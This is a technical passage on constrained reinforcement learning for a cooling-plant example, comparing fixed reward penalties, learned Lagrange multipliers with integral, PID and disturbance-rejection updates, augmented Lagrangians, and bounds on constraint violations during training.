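### When the trade-off is curved, straight or dented

The tie arises because each unit of violation saves the same amount of energy, from the first day of light cooling to the last. By contrast, at the plant in the previous section, exceeding the ceiling by x degrees saved 10x − x² units, so each further tenth of a degree saved less than the one before. If the plant's operator allows an average excess of 2 degrees, a linear penalty with a weight of 6 gives exactly the constrained solution, and no other policy ties with it. When savings diminish in this way, a designer can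 reach any budget by choosing the right fixed weight.

Real plants probably lie between the two cases, because the saving from light cooling varies with the weather. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of day, each with a different saving, and the violation cost is still 4. At a given weight, the controller uses light cooling only on the kinds of day when the saving exceeds the weighted violation cost, so the average violation cost is a multiple of 0.4. With a budget of 1, a fixed weight can reach 0.8, while the constrained optimum reaches 1 by also using light cooling on half the days of the next kind. With more kinds of day, the steps between possible averages get smaller, and the difference between the constraint and a well-chosen penalty matters less.

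A trade-off can also be dented, so that intermediate settings are worse than a mixture of the extremes. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example in *Position*, a paper on deep learning that they revised in 2026. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to

minimize cos(x) subject to sin(x) ≤ ε

In this example, cos(x) can represent energy use and sin(x) violation. Energy use falls as x rises, so the solution is the largest value of x that the constraint permits, x = arcsin(ε). For ε = 0.5, this gives x = π/6, with an energy use of 0.866 and a multiplier of 0.577.

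With a fixed weight c, the designer minimizes cos(x) + c·sin(x) instead. This function is shaped like an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end. For c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the violation is 1, twice the permitted amount. For c above 1, it is at x = 0, where there is no violation and energy use is highest. At c = 1 the two ends tie. Even with c set to the correct multiplier, 0.577, the penalized objective reaches its highest value in the range, 1.155, at the constrained solution, x = π/6. It is 1 at x = 0 and 0.577 at x = π/2.

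This example is consistent with the zero-gap theorem because the theorem allows a policy to mix values of x, while the example requires a single value. If the plant used x = 0 on half of all days and x = π/2 on the other half, its average violation would be 0.5, as permitted, and its average energy use would also be 0.5, compared with 0.866 without mixing. Mixing replaces the dent with a straight line, which reduces the gap from 0.366 to zero and makes the problem the same as the two-setting plant, with a tie at c = 1.

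The sin/cos example therefore applies when the designer has to commit to one setting, or when the network can't represent a mixture of distant actions. It also applies when the operator would not accept a plant that is well within the limit one day and far outside it the next.

A different penalty works in this example. The weighted sum above penalizes all of sin(x), including the part that the limit permits. If the designer penalizes only the excess, max(0, sin(x) − 0.5), any weight above √3 (about 1.73) makes x = π/6 the unique best choice. This is the exact penalty described in the previous section, and Ramirez and colleagues exclude such penalties from their criticism. On the two-setting plant, the equivalent would be to penalize the amount by which the long-run average exceeds 1. A reward computed separately for each day can't do that, because the average can't be determined from a single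 day.

### The cost of finding the weight

Even where a suitable penalty weight exists, the designer has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues trained an image classifier that could use at most half of its connections. They started with penalty weights of 0.001 and 1, which left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections active, and repeatedly halved the interval between them. They needed seven full training runs to come within one percentage point of the target. Training accuracy stayed between 99.96% and 100% throughout, so a poor weight did little harm in this test.

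In a second test, a simple classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. The researchers tried 20 values between 0 and 100, first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for a learned multiplier. None of the penalty weights produced an average of 70%. The average was 54% at a weight of 1 and 75% at the next value, 2.15. The learned multiplier reached 70% with 15 of the 20 step sizes. The classifier trained with it was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the nearest penalty weight that met the requirement.

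They accept that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have succeeded, and the learned multiplier itself settled at 1.83. The test shows that a step size is easier to choose than a weight, rather than that no weight would work. Learning the multiplier added about 5% to the time of each run in this test and under 2% in the other, so it is cheaper than even one extra run. But neither test involved reinforcement learning, and on the sin/cos problem the simplest multiplier updates did not converge at all. (The next section covers how multipliers move.)

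In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%. They tried fixed penalty weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. A weight of 0.1 reduced torque to 13.6% on a two-legged walker but left it at 32.8% on a swimming robot. With a learned multiplier, the six robots ended between 15.2% and 26.7%, three of them slightly over the limit.

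The comparison favours the learned multiplier partly because the fixed weights are far apart. There is a factor of 10,000 between 0.00001 and 0.1, and a suitable weight for some robots may lie in between. On the walker, the controller trained with no penalty already met the limit, at 24.6%, and earned a reward of about 3,364. The controller trained with the learned multiplier ended at 25.2% with a reward of 592.

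### Tasks that no weighted reward can single out

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues argue in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the tie is more than a tuning problem, because constraints can specify tasks that weighted rewards can't. In their example, an agent monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, from a base, R₀. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

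The solution is to choose between the two moves with equal probability at every step, so the agent spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose instead that the designer gives a reward of 1 for each step at the base and rewards of λ₁ and λ₂ for each step in the regions. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the best policy returns to the base as often as it can, which is half of all steps. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the best policy stays in R₁ permanently. If both equal 1, the agent earns the same reward everywhere, so every policy is optimal.

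Because the gap is zero, the solution is among the optimal policies at λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, but so is every other policy, and finding the solution among them is as hard as the original problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. A problem with a single weighted reward always has an optimal policy that never randomizes, while constrained problems often need randomization. Both can be true only if several policies tie at the best multiplier.

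Lagrangian methods have this problem too, since they also optimize a weighted reward at each step. A designer who stops training and installs the latest policy may get one that always uses light cooling or one that never does. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore make the multiplier an input to the policy and keep updating the multiplier while the system is in service.

Suppose the multiplier for the two-setting plant starts at 0.9 and changes each day by 0.2 times the difference between that day's violation cost and the budget. At 0.9 the controller uses light cooling, which exceeds the budget by 3 and raises the multiplier to 1.5. The controller then uses full cooling for three days, while the multiplier falls to 1.3, 1.1 and 0.9. The plant therefore uses light cooling every fourth day. This sequence meets the budget and saves 7 units a day, although no single day's rule is the constrained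 solution.

The multiplier here records how much violation has accumulated. A reward can express much more once the controller has such a record. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far to the state and penalizes the reward when the total exceeds its limit. This method also covers limits on probabilities. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a similar running total but keeps the adjustment to the reward bounded. It contrasts this with an earlier method that makes the penalty infinite once the budget runs out.

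This is a practical option for infrastructure. The European voltage standard permits about 50 low intervals a week. A controller's state could include the number already used and the time left in the week, and its reward could include a large penalty for each low interval from the 51st onward. The limitation that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues identify therefore applies to fixed weights on a state that lacks this count, not to every possible reward.

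### When a large enough weight is sufficient

All of these failures involve a budget above zero or an objective that penalises permitted behaviour. The tie no longer matters if the operator wants the limit to hold at every step and some policy can achieve that.

If the budget is zero and some multiplier λ* closes the duality gap, then at that weight no policy scores higher than the best compliant one. Raising the weight further lowers the score of every policy that ever violates the limit and leaves the scores of compliant policies unchanged. So at any weight above λ*, only compliant policies can be optimal, and the best of them is the constrained solution. On the two-setting plant, λ* is 1 and every higher weight gives full cooling. Quadratic penalties are the exception noted in the previous section, because they may have no finite λ*.

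Massiani and colleagues prove a version of this result for systems that can reach a failure state, such as a hall hot enough to trip its equipment. They assume that rewards are bounded, that the system starts in a state from which some controller can avoid failure forever, and that once failure becomes unavoidable, it happens within a maximum time, T. Under these conditions, there is a finite penalty threshold above which every optimal controller is both safe and as good as the constraint allows.

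The threshold contains a factor of 1/γᵀ because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. If a hall overheats two hours after the decisive mistake, T is 24 five-minute steps, and the factor is about 1.3 with γ = 0.99 but 12.5 with γ = 0.9. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) similarly sets its penalty large enough that the worst safe future scores higher than the best future that ends in a violation.

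Both results assume that the controller can avoid violations entirely. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, consider tasks in which chance may lead to an unsafe state whatever the controller does, so that the goal is to make this as unlikely as possible. Their penalty for reaching such a state is

(R_min − R_max) · D/C

where R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards per step, and D is the longest expected time to the end of the task. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. With rewards between −1 and 0 and an expected duration of up to 100 steps, the penalty is −200 when C is 0.5 and −1,000 when C is 0.1. The less influence the controller has over the outcome, the larger the penalty must be. In a small grid with random slips, the researchers found that larger penalties reduced failures but lengthened training.

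If no setting can keep the hall below its ceiling in a heat wave, the constrained problem has no solution, while a penalty still gives a compromise between energy and excess heat that depends on the weight. If the heat load is random and occasionally very large, no policy can guarantee zero violations. The operator then has to choose between the lowest achievable risk, however much energy that takes, and a stated amount of risk, which is a budget above zero and so brings back the ties.

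## How the learned multiplier moves, oscillates and saturates

Primal-dual training alternates between two steps. The algorithm improves the policy while holding the multiplier λ fixed, then measures the violation cost and updates λ:

λ ← clip(λ + η(J_c − d), 0, λ_max)

The algorithm estimates the violation cost J_c from recent episodes and updates λ with step size η. λ rises when J_c is above the budget d and falls when it is below. The clip keeps λ between zero and a cap. The lower limit is zero because a negative λ would reward violations.

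Until the clip acts, λ equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excesses. Control engineers call this integral control, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. An integral controller keeps adjusting its output until the error is zero, so the designer does not need to know the shadow price in advance. The disadvantage is that λ lags behind the cost. It rises for as long as the cost exceeds the budget, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the budget and is by then too high. When Stooke and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind.

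Measurement adds to the delay because J_c describes the policy that produced the last batch of episodes, and the policy has often changed since. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) computes the excess from a sliding window of recent episodes, which reduces noise but includes data from older policies. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) passes the excess through Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the signal, so a steady excess of 0.1 moves λ about as fast as a steady excess of 10.

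### A cycle that meets the budget only on average

In the two-setting plant from the previous section, the budget and the best multiplier are both 1. Suppose the algorithm finds the best policy for each λ before updating it, with η = 0.11 and λ starting at zero. Light cooling, with its violation cost of 4, is best while λ is below 1, so λ rises by 0.33 per round until it reaches 0.99. It then cycles through 1.32, 1.21, 1.10 and 0.99.

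| λ | Best policy | Violation cost | Energy saving | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Light cooling every day | 4 | 10 | 1.32 |
| 1.32 | Full cooling every day | 0 | 6 | 1.21 |
| 1.21 | Full cooling every day | 0 | 6 | 1.10 |
| 1.10 | Full cooling every day | 0 | 6 | 0.99 |
| Average | | 1 | 7 | |

The average cost equals the budget, and the average saving equals the constrained optimum of 7. But no policy in the cycle is the constrained solution, which uses light cooling on 25% of days.

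Because λ returns to its starting value, the excesses must add up to zero, so the average meets the limit. More generally, if λ starts at zero and never reaches its cap, the average excess over K rounds is at most the final λ divided by ηK. In the example, λ never exceeds 1.32, so after 100 rounds the average excess is at most 0.12.

A smaller step size doesn't fix the individual policies. With η = 0.011, λ stays between 0.99 and 1.023, very close to the best value, but the policy still switches between the two extremes. The first switch also comes after 31 rounds of light cooling, compared with four at the larger step size.

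Under average convergence, the mean performance of all the policies produced in training approaches the constrained optimum, whereas under last-iterate convergence the latest policy approaches it. To benefit from average convergence, a designer has to store the policies and pick one at random for each run, or keep updating λ after deployment, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do. Averaging the weights of the stored networks doesn't work, because a network's actions are not proportional to its weights.

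Designers more often install the latest policy or the best one saved during training. In this cycle, the best saved policy that meets the budget is full cooling every day. When cost measurements are noisy, picking the policy with the highest return among many that seem to comply also favours policies whose measured costs were low by luck. The designer can check for this by testing the chosen policy on new episodes.

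### Why the multiplier moves more slowly than the policy

In practice, training algorithms rarely find the best policy for each λ. They take small gradient steps on the policy while λ is also changing. Tessler and colleagues prove convergence for an algorithm that updates the critic (a network that predicts the penalized return) fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. The ratio of λ's step size to the policy's must shrink towards zero, so that the policy eventually faces an almost constant λ. The step sizes must also have an infinite sum, so that updates can move the parameters any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise dies out.

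Under these conditions the policy itself converges to one that meets the constraint, though not necessarily the best one. The proof also assumes that gradient steps to reduce violations never get stuck at a policy that is still over budget. Designers often use constant step sizes, which don't satisfy the conditions.

A slower λ prevents oscillation only if something damps the movement. At the plant where exceeding the ceiling by x degrees saves 10x − x² units, a budget of 2 degrees has a best multiplier of 6. If the policy and λ both change in small steps, then

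change in x = β(10 − 2x − λ)

change in λ = α(x − 2)

where β and α are their speeds. Suppose training starts at the best unpenalized setting, x = 5, with λ = 0. If λ moves four times as fast as the policy (α = 4β), x falls to about 1.5 before returning to 2, and λ peaks at 7.8 before settling at 6. If α = β, x falls to 2 without going below it. If α = β/10, x doesn't go below 2 either, but the excess over the budget takes about 12 times as long to shrink by 90%. The policy is over budget the whole time. Stooke and colleagues raise this objection to slow multipliers.

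The damping comes from the 2x term, which reflects diminishing savings. In the two-setting plant, savings don't diminish, and the equation for the share of days on light cooling becomes

change in x = 4β(1 − λ)

with α(4x − 1) as the change in λ. These are the equations of a frictionless pendulum. The share of light cooling swings around 25% indefinitely while λ swings around 1. Slowing λ down makes the swings longer and, if λ starts far from 1, wider.

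Experiments with robots look more like this second case. When Stooke and colleagues increased λ's step size on one task, the swings in cost became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared. But at the largest step sizes, λ jumped between extremes in response to noise, and the return fell. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found an almost linear relationship between return and cost on similar tasks, which would provide little damping.

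Some designers replace λ with a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. This can amplify the oscillation, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because changing the multiplier for one state also changes it for others.

### Steady growth when the budget cannot be met

If the budget d is zero, the update can raise the multiplier λ or leave it unchanged but can't lower it, because violation costs are never negative and so J_c − d can't be either. If some policy avoids violations completely, λ may stop rising once training finds it, but a single breach caused by random exploration still raises λ permanently.

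If no policy can keep the violation cost within its budget, λ grows until it reaches the cap. Suppose the budget is zero and heat waves cause an average violation cost of at least 0.3 per day whatever the controller does. With η = 0.11, λ then rises by at least 0.033 per round and reaches a cap of 100 within about 3,000 rounds. From then on, the method is a reward penalty with a fixed weight of 100.

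A very large λ also stops the controller from learning to save energy. Stooke and colleagues divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, because otherwise the penalty can make policy updates so large that training becomes unstable. At λ = 100, the reward then has a weight of about 1%.

A cap that is too low can also cause saturation. In the two-setting plant, a cap of 0.8 would leave the controller on light cooling every day, with λ at its maximum, even though the budget is achievable. A designer can tell the two causes apart by training a policy to minimize the violation cost alone. If that policy still exceeds the budget, raising the cap won't help.

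If one policy is known to meet the budget with some margin, it sets an upper limit on the best multiplier. When the duality gap is zero, no policy's Lagrangian score at the best λ is above the constrained optimum. In the two-setting plant, full cooling scores 6 + λ and the optimum is 7, so the best λ is at most 1. In general, the best λ is at most the reward the known policy gives up compared with the constrained optimum, divided by its margin below the budget. With a budget of zero there is no margin, so this calculation gives no limit. Belouadah and colleagues also assume such a margin when they derive their method.

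Other designers choose the cap by experiment. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight fixed multipliers between 0.3 and 1,000 and sets the cap at the largest value up to which the average return stays above 75% of its unpenalized level. On one task no tested value met this rule, so the designers used 0.3, which came closest. The learned multiplier peaked on average at 25% to 46% of the cap and then declined slowly, so the cap left it room to adjust. In some building studies, by contrast, multipliers reached their cap or were still rising when training ended, as the section on cooling, heating and power plants describes.

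### Drift when the right multiplier changes

The best multiplier changes with the price of electricity, as the shadow price did in the section on reward penalties. If the price quadruples in the two-setting plant, the best multiplier rises from 1 to 4. Starting from λ = 0.99 with η = 0.11, the plant uses light cooling for ten rounds before λ passes 4. If the price then returns to normal, the plant uses full cooling for 30 rounds before λ falls back below 1. The fall takes three times as long because light cooling exceeds the budget by 3 and full cooling is only 1 below it.

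The multiplier λ drifts when conditions change from one batch of episodes to the next, for example if a simulator runs through the seasons in order or a controller keeps learning in service. Varied weather and prices don't cause drift by themselves, because a single λ can suit the entire mix if each batch samples a whole year.

Changing the units of the reward has the same effect as changing the multiplier λ. Stooke and colleagues multiplied a robot's rewards by 10 and by 0.1. With the larger rewards, λ needed to be ten times higher, so it adjusted as if its step sizes were ten times smaller. The balance between reward and cost can also change within one run as the policy improves. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's size. With this correction, training was nearly identical at all three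 reward scales.

Errors in the critic can move λ to the wrong value. If the critic overestimates the violation cost by 0.2 and the algorithm uses that estimate to update λ, training settles where the true cost is 0.2 below the budget. If the critic underestimates the cost, the plant exceeds the budget while the training log appears to show compliance. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* avoids this by updating λ from measured episode costs. Tessler and colleagues also measure the original constraint directly, although their critic learns from a discounted version of it.

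Engineers can often tell these problems apart from a training log. When λ oscillates because of lag, the cost moves above and below the budget. When the budget is unattainable, the cost stays above it while λ rises. During slow drift, the cost stays near the budget while λ moves.

### Adding proportional and derivative terms

To reduce the lag, Stooke and colleagues replaced the integral update with a full PID controller, a standard design in industrial control whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

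λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Δ is the current excess, J_c − d. I is the running sum of excesses, floored at zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three gains, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update.

The proportional term reacts at once and disappears as the cost returns to the budget. With K_P = 0.1 in the two-setting plant, the term adds 0.3 to λ when the violation cost is 4 and nothing when it is 1, so λ can start to fall while the cost is still above the budget. If the policy changes gradually, this supplies the missing damping, and the plant settles at light cooling on 25% of days. The term doesn't help an algorithm that jumps to the best policy for each λ, because that policy always uses a single setting.

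The derivative term raises λ while the cost is still climbing, which can prevent an overshoot. The integral term is necessary because the proportional and derivative terms are zero once the cost holds steady at the budget, and λ must stay above zero to keep it there.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that move towards goals while avoiding hazards. In a difficult task with a four-legged robot, proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 removed most oscillations for integral gains above 0.0001. Returns stayed relatively high for integral gains below 0.1, so the designer could choose from a roughly thousandfold range. In each of four tasks, the proportional term reduced the total violation over training at integral gains below 0.1. The researchers smoothed the signals used for the proportional and derivative terms because measured costs are noisy.

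*Sauté RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multiplier updates, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, the mean violation cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it, but costs in the worst 1% of episodes exceeded 83 with PID and 64 without it.

### Estimating the disturbance

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, adapt active disturbance rejection control, a technique that estimates unknown influences on a system and compensates for them. Here the disturbance is everything that changes the violation cost apart from λ, including policy updates and noise. Their update is

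λ = (k_p + ωk_d)(J − r) + (k_d + ω)(J′ − r′) + ωk_p·∫(J − r) − r″

where J is the measured cost, r is a moving target, and each prime denotes a rate of change. The designer chooses k_p and k_d, while ω sets how fast the disturbance estimate adapts.

This is close to a PID controller, with two changes. First, the target r starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to the budget, so a policy that is far over budget at the start of training does not cause a sudden jump in λ. If the cost is steady at first and the target's speed setting is 0.1 per round, 74% of the original gap between r and the budget remains after 10 rounds and 4% after 50. Second, the algorithm adjusts ω according to how abruptly the cost has been changing, which alters all three PID gains together.

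The researchers compared the ordinary, PID and new updates within four standard learning algorithms. On a simulated racing-car task with PPO, the algorithm Stooke and colleagues also used, the cost was over its limit for 81% of training with the ordinary update, 72% with PID and 47% with the new update. With another algorithm, DDPG, the figures were 71%, 72% and 68%, so most of the benefit disappeared. In a separate PPO test, the new update violated the limit 33% of the time. Removing the moving target raised this to 65%, and removing the adjustment of ω raised it to 54%.

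The method still needs tuning, because k_p values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 gave violation rates of 70%, 33% and 20%. All three are below the 79% for PID in that test. Results also vary between experiments. For one combination of algorithm and task, the ordinary update has a violation rate of 64% in the main comparison and 87% in a later one, so smaller differences between methods are hard to interpret.

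Most of these rates describe training. In a test of PPO-trained policies on a simulated swimming robot, replacing PID with the new update cut violations from 28% to 14% and lowered the average reward slightly, from 30.1 to 29.4. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

### Quadratic terms that act at once

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on the amount by which the expected total exceeds the budget. In one simple version, the training algorithm maximizes

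J_r − λ(J_c − d) − (κ/2)·max(0, J_c − d)²

where κ sets the strength of the new term. Its effect on the policy gradient is the same as raising the multiplier to λ + κ(J_c − d) whenever the policy is over budget. The correction is therefore immediate, while λ continues to adjust slowly.

In the two-setting plant with κ = 1, the best policy exceeds the budget by 1 − λ instead of switching to light cooling every day. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.11, the excess is 1 in the first round, 0.89 in the second and 0.79 in the third. After 40 updates it is below 0.01, and the plant uses light cooling on just over 25% of days. The cycle disappears and the last policy approaches the constrained solution, provided the policy can mix the two settings and the expected total is measured accurately.

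A quadratic penalty alone would leave some violation at any finite weight (see the section on reward penalties). Here λ adds a constant marginal penalty at the limit, so the excess can fall to zero without a larger κ.

The right κ depends on how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy. Belouadah and colleagues replace κ with α/(‖∇J_c‖² + ε), which adjusts automatically. The gradient ∇J_c measures how steeply the cost changes, α is the fraction of the excess to remove, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the policy is over budget by 1 and the gradient has size 0.5, the policy must change by about 2 units to get back to the budget. If the gradient has size 5, a change of 0.2 is enough, and a larger one would overshoot. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the extra term leaves the solutions of the constrained problem unchanged, because it is zero whenever the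 policy meets the budget.

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) combines an augmented Lagrangian with policies that generate each action by gradually removing noise. It reports that this method met the cost limit on every task tested, while the multipliers in earlier methods that reuse old experience often oscillated.

When no policy can meet the budget, λ keeps growing under all of these updates, because PID and disturbance rejection retain an integral term and the augmented methods still update λ in the usual way.

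### Learned multipliers compared with the best fixed value

Spoor and colleagues trained controllers at 25 fixed values of the multiplier λ on each of four simulated navigation tasks, with ten random seeds per setting. The limit on violation cost was 25 per episode. For each task, they plotted return and cost against λ and took the value where the cost curve crossed the limit as the best fixed multiplier.

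The best value of the multiplier λ rose with difficulty across the first three tasks but fell for the hardest, so difficulty did not predict it. Above the best value, the return fell further as λ increased, and only multipliers near that value combined a high return with compliance. Differences in reward scale between tasks, which the researchers did not correct for, may explain part of the variation.

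On the two simpler tasks, the ordinary learned multiplier ended with about the same return and cost as the best fixed value. On the two harder tasks, it achieved a higher return. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to starting the multiplier near zero, which lets the controller learn the task before correcting its violations, while a fixed multiplier restricts it from the start. The explanation is plausible, but training on the hardest task had not fully converged. The advantage also comes from allowing more violations early on, which would matter if training took place on a real plant.

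They also compared the ordinary update with a version that adds only a proportional term. The table gives the best return achieved within the cost limit and the share of training steps on which the cost exceeded the limit after first reaching it.

| Task | Ordinary update: best return | Ordinary update: time over limit | With proportional term: best return | With proportional term: time over limit |
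|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | Never reached the limit | Never reached the limit |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

The proportional term made λ steadier but improved the results on only two of the four tasks. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one configuration, with both gains at 0.0001, while Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains between 0.1 and 1. The two groups used different software, so the gains may not be directly comparable, but poor tuning could explain the failure on the Goal task. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID updates must be tuned.

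The search for the best fixed multiplier took 250 training runs per task, each of 10 million steps. The ordinary learned multiplier matched or exceeded the best fixed multiplier's result on all four tasks, using the same step size of 0.035 throughout.

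## What violations occur during training

A controller that starts with no knowledge of the plant can't tell which settings will overheat the hall. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that unless the designer makes further assumptions, any method will commit violations while exploring an unknown constrained MDP, because it has to try an unsafe action at least once to learn that the action is unsafe.

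A reward penalty applies at full weight from the first episode, but it has no effect on training until the agent violates a limit. Lagrangian methods have an additional cause of early violations. The multiplier λ often starts at zero, in which case the first updates improve only the reward.

### The size of the early excess

Each update raises λ by η times the excess, where η is the step size, so the total excess before λ reaches a given value is the increase in λ divided by η. In the two-setting plant, the controller stays on light cooling, which exceeds the budget by 3, until λ passes 1.

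| Starting λ | Step size η | Rounds on light cooling before the first switch | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 31 | 93 |
| 0 | 0.11 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

If each round uses 30 days of data from a real plant, 31 rounds take about two and a half years. Starting λ at 2 avoids the early excess, but the plant then uses full cooling for ten rounds and saves one unit a day less than the constrained optimum. A larger step size also shortens the early excess but makes λ more sensitive to noise.

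Exploration also causes violations. The algorithm used by Müller and colleagues begins by choosing every action with equal probability. In the two-setting plant, this results in light cooling on half of all days and an average violation cost of 2, twice the budget, before any learning. Suppose that later in training the policy holds the hall at 26.5 °C on average, and random variation in its settings gives the temperature a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If the variation follows a normal distribution, about 16% of readings exceed the 27 °C ceiling. Lowering the average to 26 °C would reduce this to about 2% but would require more cooling. A designer can often switch off the random variation after training, so the installed controller may cause fewer violations than it did during training.

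### Counting with and without cancellation

Let πₖ be the policy in episode k. There are two common ways to add up its violations over K episodes:

with cancellation: Σ (J_c(πₖ) − d)

without cancellation: Σ max(0, J_c(πₖ) − d)

With cancellation, an episode below the budget offsets one above it. Consider two learners with a budget of 1 per episode.

| Learner | Expected cost in eight successive episodes | Total with cancellation | Total without cancellation |
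|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 4, 2, 1.5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Learner A breaks the budget every fourth episode, but it shows no net excess if safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. If both learners continue this way for 80 episodes, A's total excess without offsetting reaches 60, while B's stays at 4.5. The previous section's bound on average excess, the final λ divided by ηK, allows offsetting, so it doesn't rule out learner A.

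Even the stricter count uses each policy's expected cost. The constrained solution for the two-setting plant therefore adds nothing to either total, even though it breaks the daily limit on a quarter of days.

### What the theory guarantees, and what it assumes

Theorists also measure regret, the total reward a learner gives up over all episodes compared with the best compliant policy. If regret or total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K, its average per episode shrinks towards zero.

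Zero violation is possible when the designer already has a policy that stays below the budget. The algorithm in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) first runs this safe policy for whole episodes to gather data. It makes a cautious estimate of each policy's violation cost by adding a margin for uncertainty. Once the safe policy's cautious estimate falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget, the algorithm chooses among all policies whose cautious estimates meet the budget. With high probability, every policy it runs stays within the budget. Halving the gap between the safe policy's true cost and the budget doubles the leading term in the regret bound.

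Their other algorithm needs only the cost that some safe policy achieves, not the policy itself. It uses a multiplier and tightens the budget in episode k by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√k. The total violation then stays below a fixed bound however long training lasts, but episodes under the budget offset episodes over it in this total. The tightening can also make the budget impossible for any policy to meet. On a problem with five states, five actions and five steps, their formula at 95% confidence tightens the budget by more than 5, the largest possible cost in an episode, for about the first 12 million episodes.

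*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound without cancellation for a Lagrangian method. The method also requires a safe policy and at least a lower bound on that policy's margin. The algorithm first runs the safe policy to learn about the plant, and when the margin is small, halving it roughly quadruples the length of this phase. An augmented Lagrangian then keeps the policy from oscillating around the solution. The algorithm avoids the large linear programs of Liu and colleagues' zero-violation method, but it must still solve a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems in every episode.

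The 2024 method assumes that a safe policy exists but doesn't need to start from one. It adds a small reward for randomness in the policy and shrinks λ slightly at each update, and both changes damp the oscillation. In tests on a small random problem, the ordinary method kept violating the constraint, while the damped method's violations died away. Changing the ordinary method's step size changed the speed of the oscillation but didn't make it smaller.

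*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) improved the bound with a multiplier that doesn't accumulate. The multiplier is zero if an optimistic estimate puts the current policy within the budget, and (L + 1)/ρ otherwise, where L is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can meet the constraints. With 24 steps and a margin of 0.5, the multiplier switches between 0 and 50. The designer has to know ρ in advance. Because the estimate is optimistic, the multiplier can stay at zero while a policy is over budget, until there is enough data to show the excess.

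| Method | What the designer must supply | Bound on total violation after K episodes | Allows cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, linear program | A safe policy and its cost | Zero | No |
| Liu and colleagues, multiplier | The cost of some safe policy | Constant | Yes |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | A safe policy and its margin | Grows as √K | No |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | Neither, but a safe policy must exist | Grows as K^0.93 | No |
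| Stradi and colleagues | The largest achievable margin | Grows as √K | No |

Under the √K bound, reducing the average violation tenfold takes 100 times as many episodes, while under the K^0.93 bound it takes more than 100 trillion times as many. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the settings behind their bound are too pessimistic, and they tuned the method experimentally for their tests.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) reports a total violation that is constant apart from logarithmic factors, counted without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones. The method uses a safety margin that shrinks during training, but its regret grows as K^(5/6) instead of √K.

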